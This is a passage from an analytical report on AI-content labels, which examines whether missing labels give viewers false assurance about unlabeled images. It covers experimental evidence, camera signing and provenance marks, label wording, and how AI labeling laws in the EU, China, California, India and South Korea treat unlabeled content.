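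Readers got 28% of the answers right on the AI quiz, barely better than guessing among the four options. Afterward, they were more concerned about misinformation than the other group (by 0.31 standard deviations) and slightly less trusting of every news source in the survey, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (by 0.05 on average). But they visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more over the next three days, and after five months they were about one percentage point more likely to have kept their subscriptions.

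People who become more doubtful about images may turn to a source they consider reliable instead of giving up on news. The effect on concern may also fade. A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no such effect. But the quiz wasn't a label, and 94% of the readers already subscribed to the newspaper. People on a social media feed may have no such source to turn to, and they see labels repeatedly, so their doubt might not fade.

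*An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* (Deng and Qian, 2026), a registered randomized experiment on the Chinese question-and-answer platform Zhihu, may provide more direct evidence. It compares four versions of an AI label with a control group and measures credibility and engagement. To test for false assurance, it would also have to measure trust in posts without labels.

### Do labels do more harm than good?

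The case for net harm is that labels miss most deceptive fakes. In the earlier feed of 2,000 items, labels covered 60% of the 540 honest AI pictures but only 5% of the 60 deceptive ones. By the German estimates for AI images, labeling would lower the average honest picture's score on the authenticity scale by 0.050 and raise the average deceptive picture's by 0.006. Across all 600 pictures, labels would do net harm only if believing a deceptive fake were more than about 77 times as bad as believing an honest AI picture. That ratio isn't absurd, since mistaking someone's AI sunset for a photograph does almost no damage, while believing fabricated war footage could do a lot.

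This argument depends heavily on labels covering only 5% of the deceptive fakes. If they covered 33%, people would believe the deceptive fakes less on average too, and the argument would fail.

Labels can also do harm without any spillover to unlabeled content. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that they reduce belief in true claims that come with AI images. Platforms therefore have little reason to expect AI labels alone to make their users' beliefs about the news more accurate.

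A small spillover could add up across all the unlabeled content on a platform, but the benefit of labels also grows with the platform's size. Doubling the number of users doubles both effects, so the balance between them stays the same.

Current evidence better supports the view that the spillover is too small to matter within a single session. *It Works When It Works* reports a near-zero total effect on unlabeled synthetic images, and the German participants raised their ratings less than a fifth as much as a missing label justified. Wang and colleagues likewise found that an AI notice had only limited effects beyond the article's perceived accuracy.

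It may not describe people who have used labels for years. Suppose a viewer comes to treat every AI label as proof and updates by Bayes' rule when a label is missing. Let $p$ be the chance the viewer would have given that a fake was synthetic before looking for a label, and $\hat{c}$ the viewer's perceived coverage. Belief that a fake is real goes from $1-p$ to zero if it has a label, and to $(1-p)/(1-p\hat{c})$ if it doesn't. Setting average belief equal to its starting value gives

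$$c^{*}=p\,\hat{c}$$

A viewer who knows the true coverage always meets this threshold, because $p$ is less than 1. For other viewers, the result depends on how suspicious the fakes already looked. The German participants gave the AI images about a 73% chance of being fake, if their ratings are read as probabilities. If they had relied fully on labels and correctly believed that half of AI images had them, the break-even point would have been 37%, more than three times the 11% estimated from their actual reactions.

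The break-even point is lower for convincing fakes, because a missing label can add little when the viewer is already nearly certain the fake is real. If a viewer believes coverage is 90% and would have given a fake only a 10% chance of being synthetic, the break-even point is 9% actual coverage. At 33% actual coverage, this viewer's average belief that a fake is real would fall for fakes that had seemed less than about 37% likely to be synthetic, and rise for more suspicious ones.

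## Can marks for authentic content or clearer labels prevent false assurance?

Marks for authentic content and clearer labels can probably reduce false assurance, but neither is likely to prevent it. Authenticity marks have the most direct support, because Pennycook and colleagues found that "TRUE" stamps on verified headlines eliminated the implied truth effect. But only some recent cameras and phones can sign a photograph, and widespread signing would cast doubt on genuine pictures from people without such equipment. Clearer wording helps people understand the labels they see, but its effect on how they judge unlabeled images appears to be untested.

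### Cameras that sign photographs

Marks for authentic content distinguish verified photographs from other pictures without an AI label. A viewer who sees neither an authenticity mark nor an AI label then knows only that nobody has established where the picture came from.

How suspicious that should make the viewer depends on how many photographs have a mark. If $a$ is the share of real items with an authenticity mark, and no item has the wrong mark, the odds that an unmarked item is synthetic are

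$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-c}{1-a}$$

When both kinds of mark are in use, the chance that an unmarked item is synthetic equals the synthetic share of the whole feed only if $a$ equals $c$. In the earlier feed of 1,000 items, 30% are synthetic and labels cover 33% of those. Marking 80% of the photographs would raise the chance that an unmarked item is synthetic to 59%.

Apple introduced its own signing system, Reference Image, with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that the photographer must switch to a special camera mode, in which the sensor signs its raw data before any processing. If the photographer later wants a verified picture, the phone sends the data to Apple's servers, which check the signature, do the minimum processing needed to make the picture viewable, and add Apple's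 signature. The result shows what the sensor recorded, even if the photographer has edited the ordinary copy. Gregory, who helped build earlier tools of this kind at WITNESS, considers it the most reliable approach so far.

A signed photograph can still mislead, because someone can point a signing camera at a screen showing an AI image. YouTube acknowledges this loophole for its "Captured with a camera" notice. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can check that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject and not a flat screen. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks look for photographed screens.

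Signing can help expose some false captions. According to the technical post quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026), Apple guarantees that the photographer took the picture between two recorded times, and phones refresh the earlier time about every 15 minutes on average. Such a record would have exposed the 2014 fire photograph with the caption about Sean Combs's mansion. But Apple's verification doesn't rely on location, so it wouldn't expose a new photograph of one city captioned as another.

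### How viewers respond to provenance records

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed 595 people in the United States and the United Kingdom the same nine social media posts twice. In the second round, an icon on each picture or video opened a record of who had made and edited it.

The records worked best when they showed that a post's image was a fake made from several pictures. Belief in those posts' false claims fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale.

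About half the participants saw only normal records. For the others, some records were "incomplete," meaning they didn't cover every edit, or "invalid," meaning someone had tampered with them. The researchers did not explain these terms in advance. The table shows how much belief in the posts' claims changed after participants saw the records.

| Record on the post | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
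| Normal, no faulty records in the feed | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| Normal, some faulty records in the feed | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

When every record was normal, the records did not make true claims more believable. For the same posts, normal records seemed slightly more reassuring beside faulty ones, by 0.09 points. The difference between the first two rows is larger because they cover different sets of posts.

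An invalid record lowered belief in true claims by more than one point. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of a record with the credibility of the content. A genuine photograph whose record broke during an ordinary edit could therefore seem less credible than one that never had a record. The experiment can't show how people would treat a picture without a record, because every post in the second round had one.

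Records may also make false claims about genuine pictures more convincing. One post paired a real photograph of a meteor above a volcano with the false claim that the meteor had fallen in. For lifestyle posts with unaltered pictures, the records raised belief in the claims by 0.21 points but brought participants no closer to the truth on average, which suggests that belief rose in false claims as well as true ones. A "Captured with a camera" notice could strengthen the mistake that Höltervennhoff and colleagues found with missing AI labels, since it confirms that the picture is real but not that the caption is true.

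### Who can supply a mark?

Signing is available on some professional cameras and a few phones:

- Canon (2026) began rolling out a system for news organizations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May, designed for two camera models.
- Sony has listed five cameras that can sign video and announced plans for four more. Its service for individual photographers supports only still images.
- Google has built Content Credentials into its Pixel camera, according to Gregory.
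- Apple offers Reference mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, which start at $1,199, according to the press release quoted by Tsai (2026), in *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max*.

The industry's totals don't show how many published photographs have a signature. The Content Authenticity Initiative celebrated a membership milestone in *5,000 members* (2025), but that total counts members rather than devices, and a news organization that joins may sign all of its photographs or none. C2PA's public list of products that conform to its standard doesn't show how often people use them either.

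Many viewers won't see the marks that exist. Platforms often strip metadata from uploads. PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) reported that when YouTube launched its "Captured with a camera" notice in 2024, it put the notice in the expanded description. To get the notice, creators have to film with supported tools and leave the sound and visuals unedited. YouTube's help page explains that a missing notice doesn't mean someone altered the video, but few viewers are likely to read it.

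If signing became common among professionals, genuine pictures from everyone else would look more suspicious. Suppose professionals took 500 of the 700 real photographs in the feed of 1,000 items and signed 90% of them, while bystanders took the other 200 and signed 5%. If AI labels covered 33% of the synthetic items, an unmarked item would have a 46% chance of being synthetic, up from 22% without authenticity marks. The 46% figure would be correct for unmarked items as a group, but bystanders would have taken 79% of the real photographs among them, possibly including the only pictures of a police shooting or an air strike.

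Some photographers have signing equipment but can't safely use it. Apple (2026) warns that systems based on the C2PA standard can link a picture to a person or device, which could put people working in dangerous conditions at risk. The World Privacy Forum notes that the absence of C2PA metadata can itself count against an item. The standard lets people remove some sensitive details and recommends that signing be optional, but the Forum warns that companies could override these protections.

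Apple tries to avoid this problem by putting the same Apple signature on every verified picture, with no public credential for the photographer. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) objected that this anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Apple's approach also doesn't help a witness with an older phone.

### Telling viewers what the labels miss

A platform could instead put an "origin unknown" notice on every unmarked item. The notice would be meant to correct people who think a missing label means the platform has checked the item. It would add no information for people who already know the labels' coverage.

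Telling people what share of AI content is labeled would address that mistake more directly. In the feed of 1,000 items, a viewer who had believed the share was 90% should then raise their estimate of how many unlabeled items are AI-generated from 4% to 22%.

The headline study gives a reason to doubt that explanations work so well. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* accurately cites it as evidence that the implied truth effect survives an explanation of the labeling rule. But the study had no group that saw warnings without the explanation, so it can't show whether the explanation reduced the effect.

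Participants in that study read the explanation once, before the headlines. A notice on each post would be harder to forget, but it might alarm people. In the closest test, an experiment by Feng and colleagues, an "incomplete" record lowered belief in a genuine news post's claim by 0.43 points compared with a normal record on the same post. "Incomplete" suggests that something has gone wrong, so "origin unknown" might be less damaging. If most posts in the feed carried the notice, people might also stop noticing it.

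Coverage figures would need regular updates too. If Instagram's rates in the March and September upload tests (14% and 82%) were its true coverage and 30% of the feed was synthetic, an unlabeled item in September would have a 7% chance of being synthetic. Someone still using the March figure would estimate 27%. An overall average would also hide lower coverage of deceptive fakes, so platforms would ideally report coverage of those fakes separately.

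Platforms may already know more about these effects than they have published. Leibowicz describes a March 2024 workshop where some industry participants said that most of the labels they had tested did more harm than good and made people distrust accurate content. She wants companies to share such results and wants public education to explain that labels don't catch every manipulated item. An experiment could show people the same partly labeled feed with no explanation, a general warning, or a statement of the labels' actual coverage, and compare their trust in unlabeled photographs and unlabeled fakes.

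### Wording and added detail

Labels about process and labels about harm have different effects. In the second experiment of *Labeling AI-generated media online*, participants rated "AI-generated" 0.65 standard deviations higher than "Misleading" for helping them understand how the content was made. In the first experiment, "False," "Manipulated" and "Artificial" labels made participants less willing to share a post, while "AI-generated" had no clear effect.

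The wording of a label should also affect what people infer when it is missing. A missing "AI-generated" label suggests that the picture is a photograph, while a missing "Misleading" label suggests that the whole post has passed a check, which would be a broader false assurance. Pawelczyk and colleagues used both kinds of wording but did not compare their effects on unlabeled images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* can't provide that comparison because each participant saw only one post.

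Who applies the label may matter less than people expect. In *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025) tested labels from an AI system, fact-checkers and other users on 1,018 people in the Netherlands. All the labels identified the picture as AI-generated and the post as misleading. Their effectiveness did not differ significantly overall, though labels from other users worked best on false images about immigration. Again, the study measured belief only in the false posts.

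More detail makes labels clearer without necessarily changing what people believe. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 105 students saw AI images with one of three labels. The shortest label identified the image only as AI-generated, while the longest also described the image, named the model and warned that the image might not accurately represent real events. On five-point scales, students rated the longest label 0.7 points clearer and 1.1 points more informative than the shortest, but they found the images about equally believable with all three labels. The students also saw real images without labels, but the researchers left those images out of the analysis.

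That warning concerned the accuracy of the labeled image. A note saying that AI labels don't show whether claims are true would address a different mistake, but if it were inside the label, it would be missing from the unlabeled posts where people most need it. For the note to help with a false caption on an unlabeled photograph, readers would have to remember it from an earlier AI image. A reminder beside the captions of unlabeled news photographs might work better, although it could also make people doubt true captions.

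Credits that name exactly what AI changed could encourage more people to disclose its use. While developing *Unspectacular Feed*, researchers interviewed a magazine creator who had extended pictures with AI without saying so. The creator feared that viewers would scroll past a labeled post, assuming AI had made all of it. The finished system lets creators mark the altered parts of a picture and explain why they changed them, and viewers can blur those parts.

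Fifteen creators and 15 viewers tested the system with images about the U.S.-Iran conflict. Viewers became more aware of partial edits, but liking a disclosure did not consistently lead them to trust what the picture showed. That is a good sign, because an honest account of an edit doesn't prove that a caption is true. But detailed credits could create false assurance within a single image. If the smoke is credited to AI, a viewer may assume that the damaged building beneath it is real.

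### Labeling only high-risk content, or removing it

A platform could label only AI content that might seriously mislead people, as Meta does with its "High Risk AI" label. A missing high-risk label would be very weak evidence that an item was made without AI, but it could be better evidence that the item was not a deceptive fake.

The table uses the earlier feed of 2,000 items, with 540 honest AI pictures and 60 deceptive ones. It assumes that a platform focusing on high-risk content could find 33% of the deceptive pictures, while a platform trying to label all AI content would label 60% of the honest pictures and 5% of the deceptive ones.

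| Policy | Unlabeled items that are synthetic | Unlabeled items that are deceptive fakes |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 30% | 3.0% |
| Label all AI content | 16% | 3.4% |
| Label only high-risk AI content | 29% | 2.0% |
| Remove high-risk AI content | 29% | 2.0% |

High-risk labeling does better on deceptive fakes here only because it finds more of them. The platform would have to judge what a post claims and how much harm it could do, which is slower and easier to dispute than reading a watermark. Meta failed to apply its high-risk label to the Haifa video even after six users reported it.

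Viewers would also need to know which rule the platform follows. Someone who thought labels covered 90% of all AI content would expect 4% of the unlabeled items to be synthetic, when the actual share would be 29%. A "High-risk AI" label would make the rule clearer than an "AI-generated" label, but only to people who have seen it, and it would rarely appear under a selective policy.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* suggests combining labels with removal, reduced distribution or penalties for accounts. If removal finds the same fakes as high-risk labeling, it leaves the same items unlabeled. Removal protects people more completely from the fakes it finds, because nobody sees them, whereas many people overlook the label on a fake or believe the fake anyway.

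But removal hides the information that viewers need to judge how well it works. Viewers who believed that the platform removed 90% of deceptive fakes would expect six in the feed when 40 remained. Nothing in the feed would correct them, and they might assume that any post still up had passed a check. Removing a genuine photograph by mistake is also worse than mislabeling it, because viewers can no longer examine the evidence themselves.

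### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | Evidence so far | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Mark authentic content | "TRUE" stamps eliminated the implied truth effect for unstamped headlines. Feng and colleagues tested only posts with provenance records. | Unsigned genuine photographs look suspicious, and false captions on signed ones may seem more credible. |
| Add an "origin unknown" notice | No direct test. "Incomplete" records lowered belief in a true claim. | People may distrust honest posts or learn to ignore the notice. |
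| Tell users how much labels miss | The implied truth effect appeared despite an explanation, but no group saw warnings without one. | Figures go out of date, and averages hide low coverage of deceptive fakes. |
| Choose process or harm wording | Both reduce belief in labeled fakes, according to *Labeling AI-generated media online*. Effects on unlabeled items remain uncompared. | A missing harm label may suggest that a claim is true. |
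| Add detail or name what AI changed | Chen and colleagues found clearer labels but no change in how believable images seemed. *Unspectacular Feed* made viewers more aware of partial edits. | Parts of a picture that the credit doesn't mention may look genuine. |
| Label only high-risk content | No direct test of trust in unlabeled items. | People may think that unlabeled AI pictures are photographs. |
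| Remove high-risk content | No direct test of trust in what remains. | Viewers can't see how much the platform misses, and mistakes remove real evidence. |

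## What do labeling laws do about the content they leave unlabeled?

Labeling laws in the EU, China, California, India and South Korea require companies to mark or label much AI-generated content, but they do little about how people interpret content without a label. China goes furthest, because its platforms must put a "suspected" notice on posts where they detect traces of AI. None of these laws requires platforms to tell viewers how much AI-generated content the labels miss, or to measure whether labels change trust in unlabeled content.

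### One picture under five laws

Suppose someone makes a realistic picture of a flooded street with a popular AI tool, and a friend posts a screenshot of it on a large social media platform.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally. Providers must put a machine-readable mark in the pictures their systems generate and make a way of detecting it available. A newspaper that generates a deepfake is a deployer and must label it visibly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) place deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and share on social media outside the Act. A platform that only hosts a deepfake isn't a deployer either, although the Commission "strongly encourages" platforms to preserve marks. A deepfake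 can therefore appear on social media without a visible label even if everyone has obeyed the Act.

China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content also require a user who posts an AI-generated picture to declare that it is synthetic. The platform must check the file's metadata and choose one of three notices. If the metadata identifies the picture as AI-generated, the notice must say so. If only the user has declared it, the notice says that the picture may be AI-generated. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects other traces of AI, the notice says that the picture is suspected to be AI-generated.

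California's AI Transparency Act requires the developer of a tool with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The developer must also offer a visible label, but the user can decline it. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, requires large platforms to look for provenance data and show users what they find, starting in January 2027. A screenshot without that data would still appear without a notice.

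India amended its rules for online services in February 2026. Services that create realistic synthetic images, audio or video must now label them and embed provenance data where feasible. The largest social media platforms must ask users whether a post is synthetic, take reasonable technical steps to check the answer, and label synthetic posts.

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires businesses that offer AI products or services to make sure that users can recognize realistic synthetic images, video and sound. When the Act took effect in January 2026, it did not require a person who shared such an image to label it. In December 2025, the government had announced that it would seek to require people who post AI-generated advertisements to label them.

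| | EU | China | California | India | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | August 2026 | September 2025 | August 2026; platform duties start in January 2027 | February 2026 | January 2026, with no fines for at least a year |
| Who must mark files | Providers of AI systems | AI services open to the public | Developers with over 1 million monthly users | Services that create synthetic media | Businesses offering generative AI |
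| Who must show a label | Professional users | AI services, platforms and people who post | Developers must offer one; large platforms must show provenance data from 2027 | Services that create synthetic media and the largest platforms | Businesses offering generative AI |
| Main exemptions | Personal use, minor edits, text that a person has reviewed | Users can request a file without a visible label | Text, smaller developers | Text, routine edits | Internal use, cases where the use of AI is obvious |
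| Open-weight developers | Covered for complete systems, not for models alone | Duties fall on services, not on models alone | Covered above the user threshold; download sites have duties from 2027 | Duties fall on online services | Covered if they offer an AI product or service |
| Must platforms preserve marks? | No, only encouraged | They must check for marks and add their own record | Large platforms must not knowingly strip them from 2027 | Services that create synthetic media must not enable removal | No duty in the Act |
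| Is removal punished? | No general ban | Yes, including supplying tools for it | Only for companies | Services can lose legal protection | Not by the Act |
| Marks for authentic or uncertain content | None required | "May be" and "suspected" notices | New cameras and phones must offer signing from 2028 | None | None |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 regulation amending the Act, gave companies with generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to start marking their output. The extension didn't apply to the duty to label deepfakes. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national regulators to use them as their main reference.

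### The gaps that matter most

The exemption for personal use is probably the EU's most important gap, because a viewer can't tell whether a deepfake came from a company or from someone acting privately. If private individuals posted 60 of every 100 deepfakes in a feed, only 40 would be labeled even if every professional complied. The AI provider would still have to mark the other 60 files, so a platform could often recognize and label them, but the AI Act doesn't require it to.

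According to heise online's *AI Transparency*, the May 2026 draft of the guidelines would have narrowed this gap by requiring a label on private content that appeared on social platforms and could influence political opinion. It still exempted an AI-generated Christmas card sent to friends. The final guidelines exempt personal deepfakes on social media without the condition about political opinion, but someone who regularly earns money from such posts still counts as a professional.

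Labeling law is also weak on platforms. Article 50 requires providers to inform people about AI content no later than when they first encounter it. For machine-readable marks, however, the European Commission interprets the first encounter as the moment when a person decides to check an item and opens a detection tool. A provider can therefore meet its duty even if someone scrolling past a picture never learns that it is synthetic.

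The EU's Digital Services Act partly compensates for this. It requires the largest online platforms to reduce serious risks to elections and public debate, and it lists prominent marks on deceptive images, audio and video as one possible measure. That measure also covers fakes made without AI. But a platform could choose other measures, so viewers can't assume that it labels every deepfake it finds.

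The AI Act also does not require labels on deepfakes made before 2 August 2026, though the Commission encourages professionals to add them. The fabricated June 2025 video of ruins in Haifa would apparently need no label under the Act even if a company reposted it today. This gap should shrink as older material becomes less common, but people often repost old footage when a new conflict begins.

Leaving minor edits unlabeled matters less. The Commission's examples of edits that need no machine-readable mark include blurring faces, colorizing a black-and-white picture and filling in pixels to change a picture's shape. Adding or removing a person needs a mark if it changes the picture's meaning. A missing label therefore doesn't mean that AI never touched a photograph, but labeling every small edit would repeat the problem Meta had with its "Made with AI" label.

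The exemption for text is harder to interpret. AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest needs a label unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must include fact-checking, and a spelling check is not enough. An unlabeled news article could therefore be any of the following:

- an article that a person wrote, whether or not anyone checked it
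- an article that AI wrote and an editor checked
- an article that AI wrote and the publisher failed to label.

A reader who assumes that a person wrote an unlabeled text could be wrong, because the rule also exempts AI text that someone has checked. It could also be wrong to assume that someone checked the facts, since human-written text needs no label even if nobody checked it. The rule makes sense if its purpose is to identify AI text that nobody has checked, but the label then no longer describes only how the text was made.

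Much other text needs no visible label in the EU, including novels, most product descriptions and private messages. California's law doesn't cover text, and India's definition of synthetic content covers only sound and pictures.

### Open models and foreign posts

In the EU, Article 50 has no general exemption for open-source AI systems, so an image app has to mark its output even if its code is free. But a developer who releases a model on its own, without an app around it, has no marking duty under Article 50 because the model is not a "system." The European Commission encourages such developers to build marks into their models. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft of the EU's code of practice similarly recommended encoding marks in the model's weights.

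A company that modifies an existing generative system and offers it under its own name becomes a provider and must mark the output, but a person who runs a downloaded model for personal use isn't a provider and doesn't have to mark anything.

From January 2027, California's AB 853 bars sites that distribute models from knowingly offering generative AI systems that don't embed the required disclosures. This could make unmarked models harder to find, but it won't remove copies that people have already downloaded, and the word "knowingly" gives some protection to a site that hasn't tested a model.

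Most social media feeds mix content from several countries. EU law covers foreign professionals who expect people in the EU to see their deepfakes, including those who post them on the open internet, but it is harder to enforce against an anonymous account abroad. The Act doesn't apply to foreign companies whose content reaches the EU only through channels they could not foresee or control.

Suppose 30% of both domestic and foreign posts in a feed are synthetic, and labels cover 80% of the domestic synthetic posts but only 20% of the foreign ones. An unlabeled post then has an 8% chance of being synthetic if it is domestic and a 26% chance if it is foreign. Someone who had learned from domestic posts to trust unlabeled content would trust unlabeled foreign posts far too much, and might not know which posts were foreign.

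China's "suspected" notices could also change what people infer from posts without one. Unlike the "origin unknown" notice discussed earlier, a "suspected" notice does not appear on everything that lacks a verified origin, so viewers may reasonably conclude that the platform checked an unmarked post for traces of AI and found none. That conclusion is only as reliable as the platform's detector. The notices could raise both coverage and perceived coverage, and nobody knows which would rise more.

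### When people hear about the law before labels improve

A new law can raise perceived coverage in a day, because people hear that companies must now label AI content, but actual coverage improves more slowly as generators add marks and platforms become able to read them. Official publicity could widen this gap between perceived and actual coverage. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen introduced the EU's code of practice in June 2026 by saying that Europeans have "a right to know whether what they see, hear or read" involved AI, in a press release reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *European Commission published the final Code of Practice on marking and labelling* (2026). That right is much broader than the one the Act provides, since personal deepfakes and reviewed text need no label. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling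 AI-generated content* (2026) specifies that the Act requires clear labels "in key cases," but people who saw only a headline would have missed that qualification.

Suppose that in the earlier feed of 1,000 items, 300 of them synthetic, labels cover 33% of the synthetic items before a law and 50% afterward, while perceived coverage rises from 40% to 90%.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
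| Actual coverage | 33% | 50% |
| Perceived coverage | 40% | 90% |
| Unlabeled items that are synthetic | 22% | 18% |
| Share the viewer expects | 20% | 4% |
| Average error over the whole feed | 0.156 | 0.139 |

After the law, the viewer's belief about unlabeled items goes from nearly right to badly wrong, but the average error still falls because the law adds labels to 51 more synthetic items. A viewer who knew the true coverage after the law would have an error of 0.124, so the overconfident viewer gets only about half of the possible benefit.

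The outcome depends on how far actual coverage rises. If perceived coverage jumped to 90% while actual coverage stayed at 33%, the viewer's error would rise to 0.186. Actual coverage would have to reach about 44% for the viewer to be as accurate as before. A labeling law that companies mostly ignore could therefore be worse than no law, even if it removed no labels and caused no new fakes.

No published study appears to have tested whether a labeling law makes people think more AI content is labeled, let alone whether that belief grows faster than actual labeling. In their second headline experiment, Altay and Gilardi promised participants explicit labels, much as a mandate does, but they had no comparison group without the promise. A law could also have the opposite effect if publicity about deepfakes made people more suspicious of everything.

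The start of the EU's law in August 2026 was a good opportunity for a test. Researchers could have asked people in the EU and in a similar country outside it, before and after that date, how much AI content they thought was labeled. With upload tests in both places, they could have seen whether beliefs changed faster than actual labeling. A survey now could still compare perceived with actual coverage, but it couldn't measure what people believed before the law took effect.

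### Do regulators consider unlabeled content?

The European Commission says the EU's marking rule aims to help people distinguish AI content from other content, such as work created by humans. This depends partly on what people infer from a missing mark, since they can use marks to identify human work only by their absence. But the parts of the guidelines that cover marking and labeling do not address whether people will trust unmarked content too much.

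The Commission explains that telling people they are talking to a chatbot should help them adjust their trust and avoid relying on it too heavily. The same concern would apply to unlabeled images, but the guidelines don't extend it to them.

The EU's quality standards for marks don't measure trust either. Marks have to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, and the Commission defines all four in terms of identifying AI content. The code of practice comes slightly closer. According to the law firm PLMJ, it treats a detection tool as effective if people can access it and understand the results, and companies have to assess this from the user's point of view because there is no set numerical measure. That assessment would show whether people understand a "not detected" result, but not what they believe about unlabeled posts they never check.

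PLMJ reports that the code will also give only specialists access to forensic detection for unlabeled content, such as items that have lost their marks, and to other less reliable methods. This is a sensible precaution because false results could discredit real photographs, but it leaves ordinary viewers with tools that mostly detect intact marks.

None of the other four regimes requires companies to measure trust in unlabeled content either. The EU could address this through two existing processes, without a new law. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, must review the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The largest platforms must also assess the risks their services pose to public debate. Either process could include surveys of how much AI-generated content people think is labeled.

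### The case for mandates

Virkkunen's argument that people have a right to know doesn't depend on labels making them more accurate. A person might be entitled to know that a voice on the radio is synthetic, just as a shopper is entitled to a list of ingredients, even if knowing never changes what they believe. Evidence of a small implied authenticity effect therefore doesn't refute the argument.

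Critics can reply that the laws recognize the right to know how content was made only selectively. Someone deceived by a private individual's deepfake has the same interest in knowing its origin as someone deceived by a company's advertisement, but the EU requires a label only for the advertisement. If people have this right, they also have a strong claim to know when the labeling system can't provide that information.

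A second defense is that fines make companies take marking seriously. Fines under the AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so an image app with a turnover of €500,000 would face at most €15,000. This smaller maximum is a weaker incentive for the small apps and websites that often added no marks in 2025.

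Fines also influence identifiable companies more than anonymous deceivers. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* notes that if someone strips a robust mark from a deepfake and spreads it widely, it could be difficult to say who is liable. China's ban on removing marks is clearer, but the authorities still have to find whoever removed them. Fines are therefore likely to increase the labeling of mostly honest content. Defenders of these laws can answer that if every popular tool added robust marks, deception would take more effort and some people would not bother.

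Shared standards are the strongest practical argument for mandates. Marks are useful only if platforms can read them, and in March 2026 platforms missed many intact marks because generators stored them in different places. A company gains little from fixing this alone. The EU's code helps by requiring most signatories to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, though it exempts text under 200 tokens from watermarking (Wilson Sonsini, *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice*, 2026). Signatories also agree to keep existing marks, where feasible, when their AI systems transform a file, and to prohibit users from stripping metadata (IPTC, 2026). Around 190 organizations had signed by the end of July 2026 (CADE, *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*, 2026).

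The code is voluntary, and Article 50 does not require platforms to read standardized marks. California's requirements for platforms may therefore do more to get content visibly labeled than another improvement in watermarking. Once enough people own devices that sign photographs, those requirements would also let viewers see that a picture came from a camera. Until then, better standards will mostly identify AI content from companies that comply, and viewers will still need to know how much AI content comes from everyone else.
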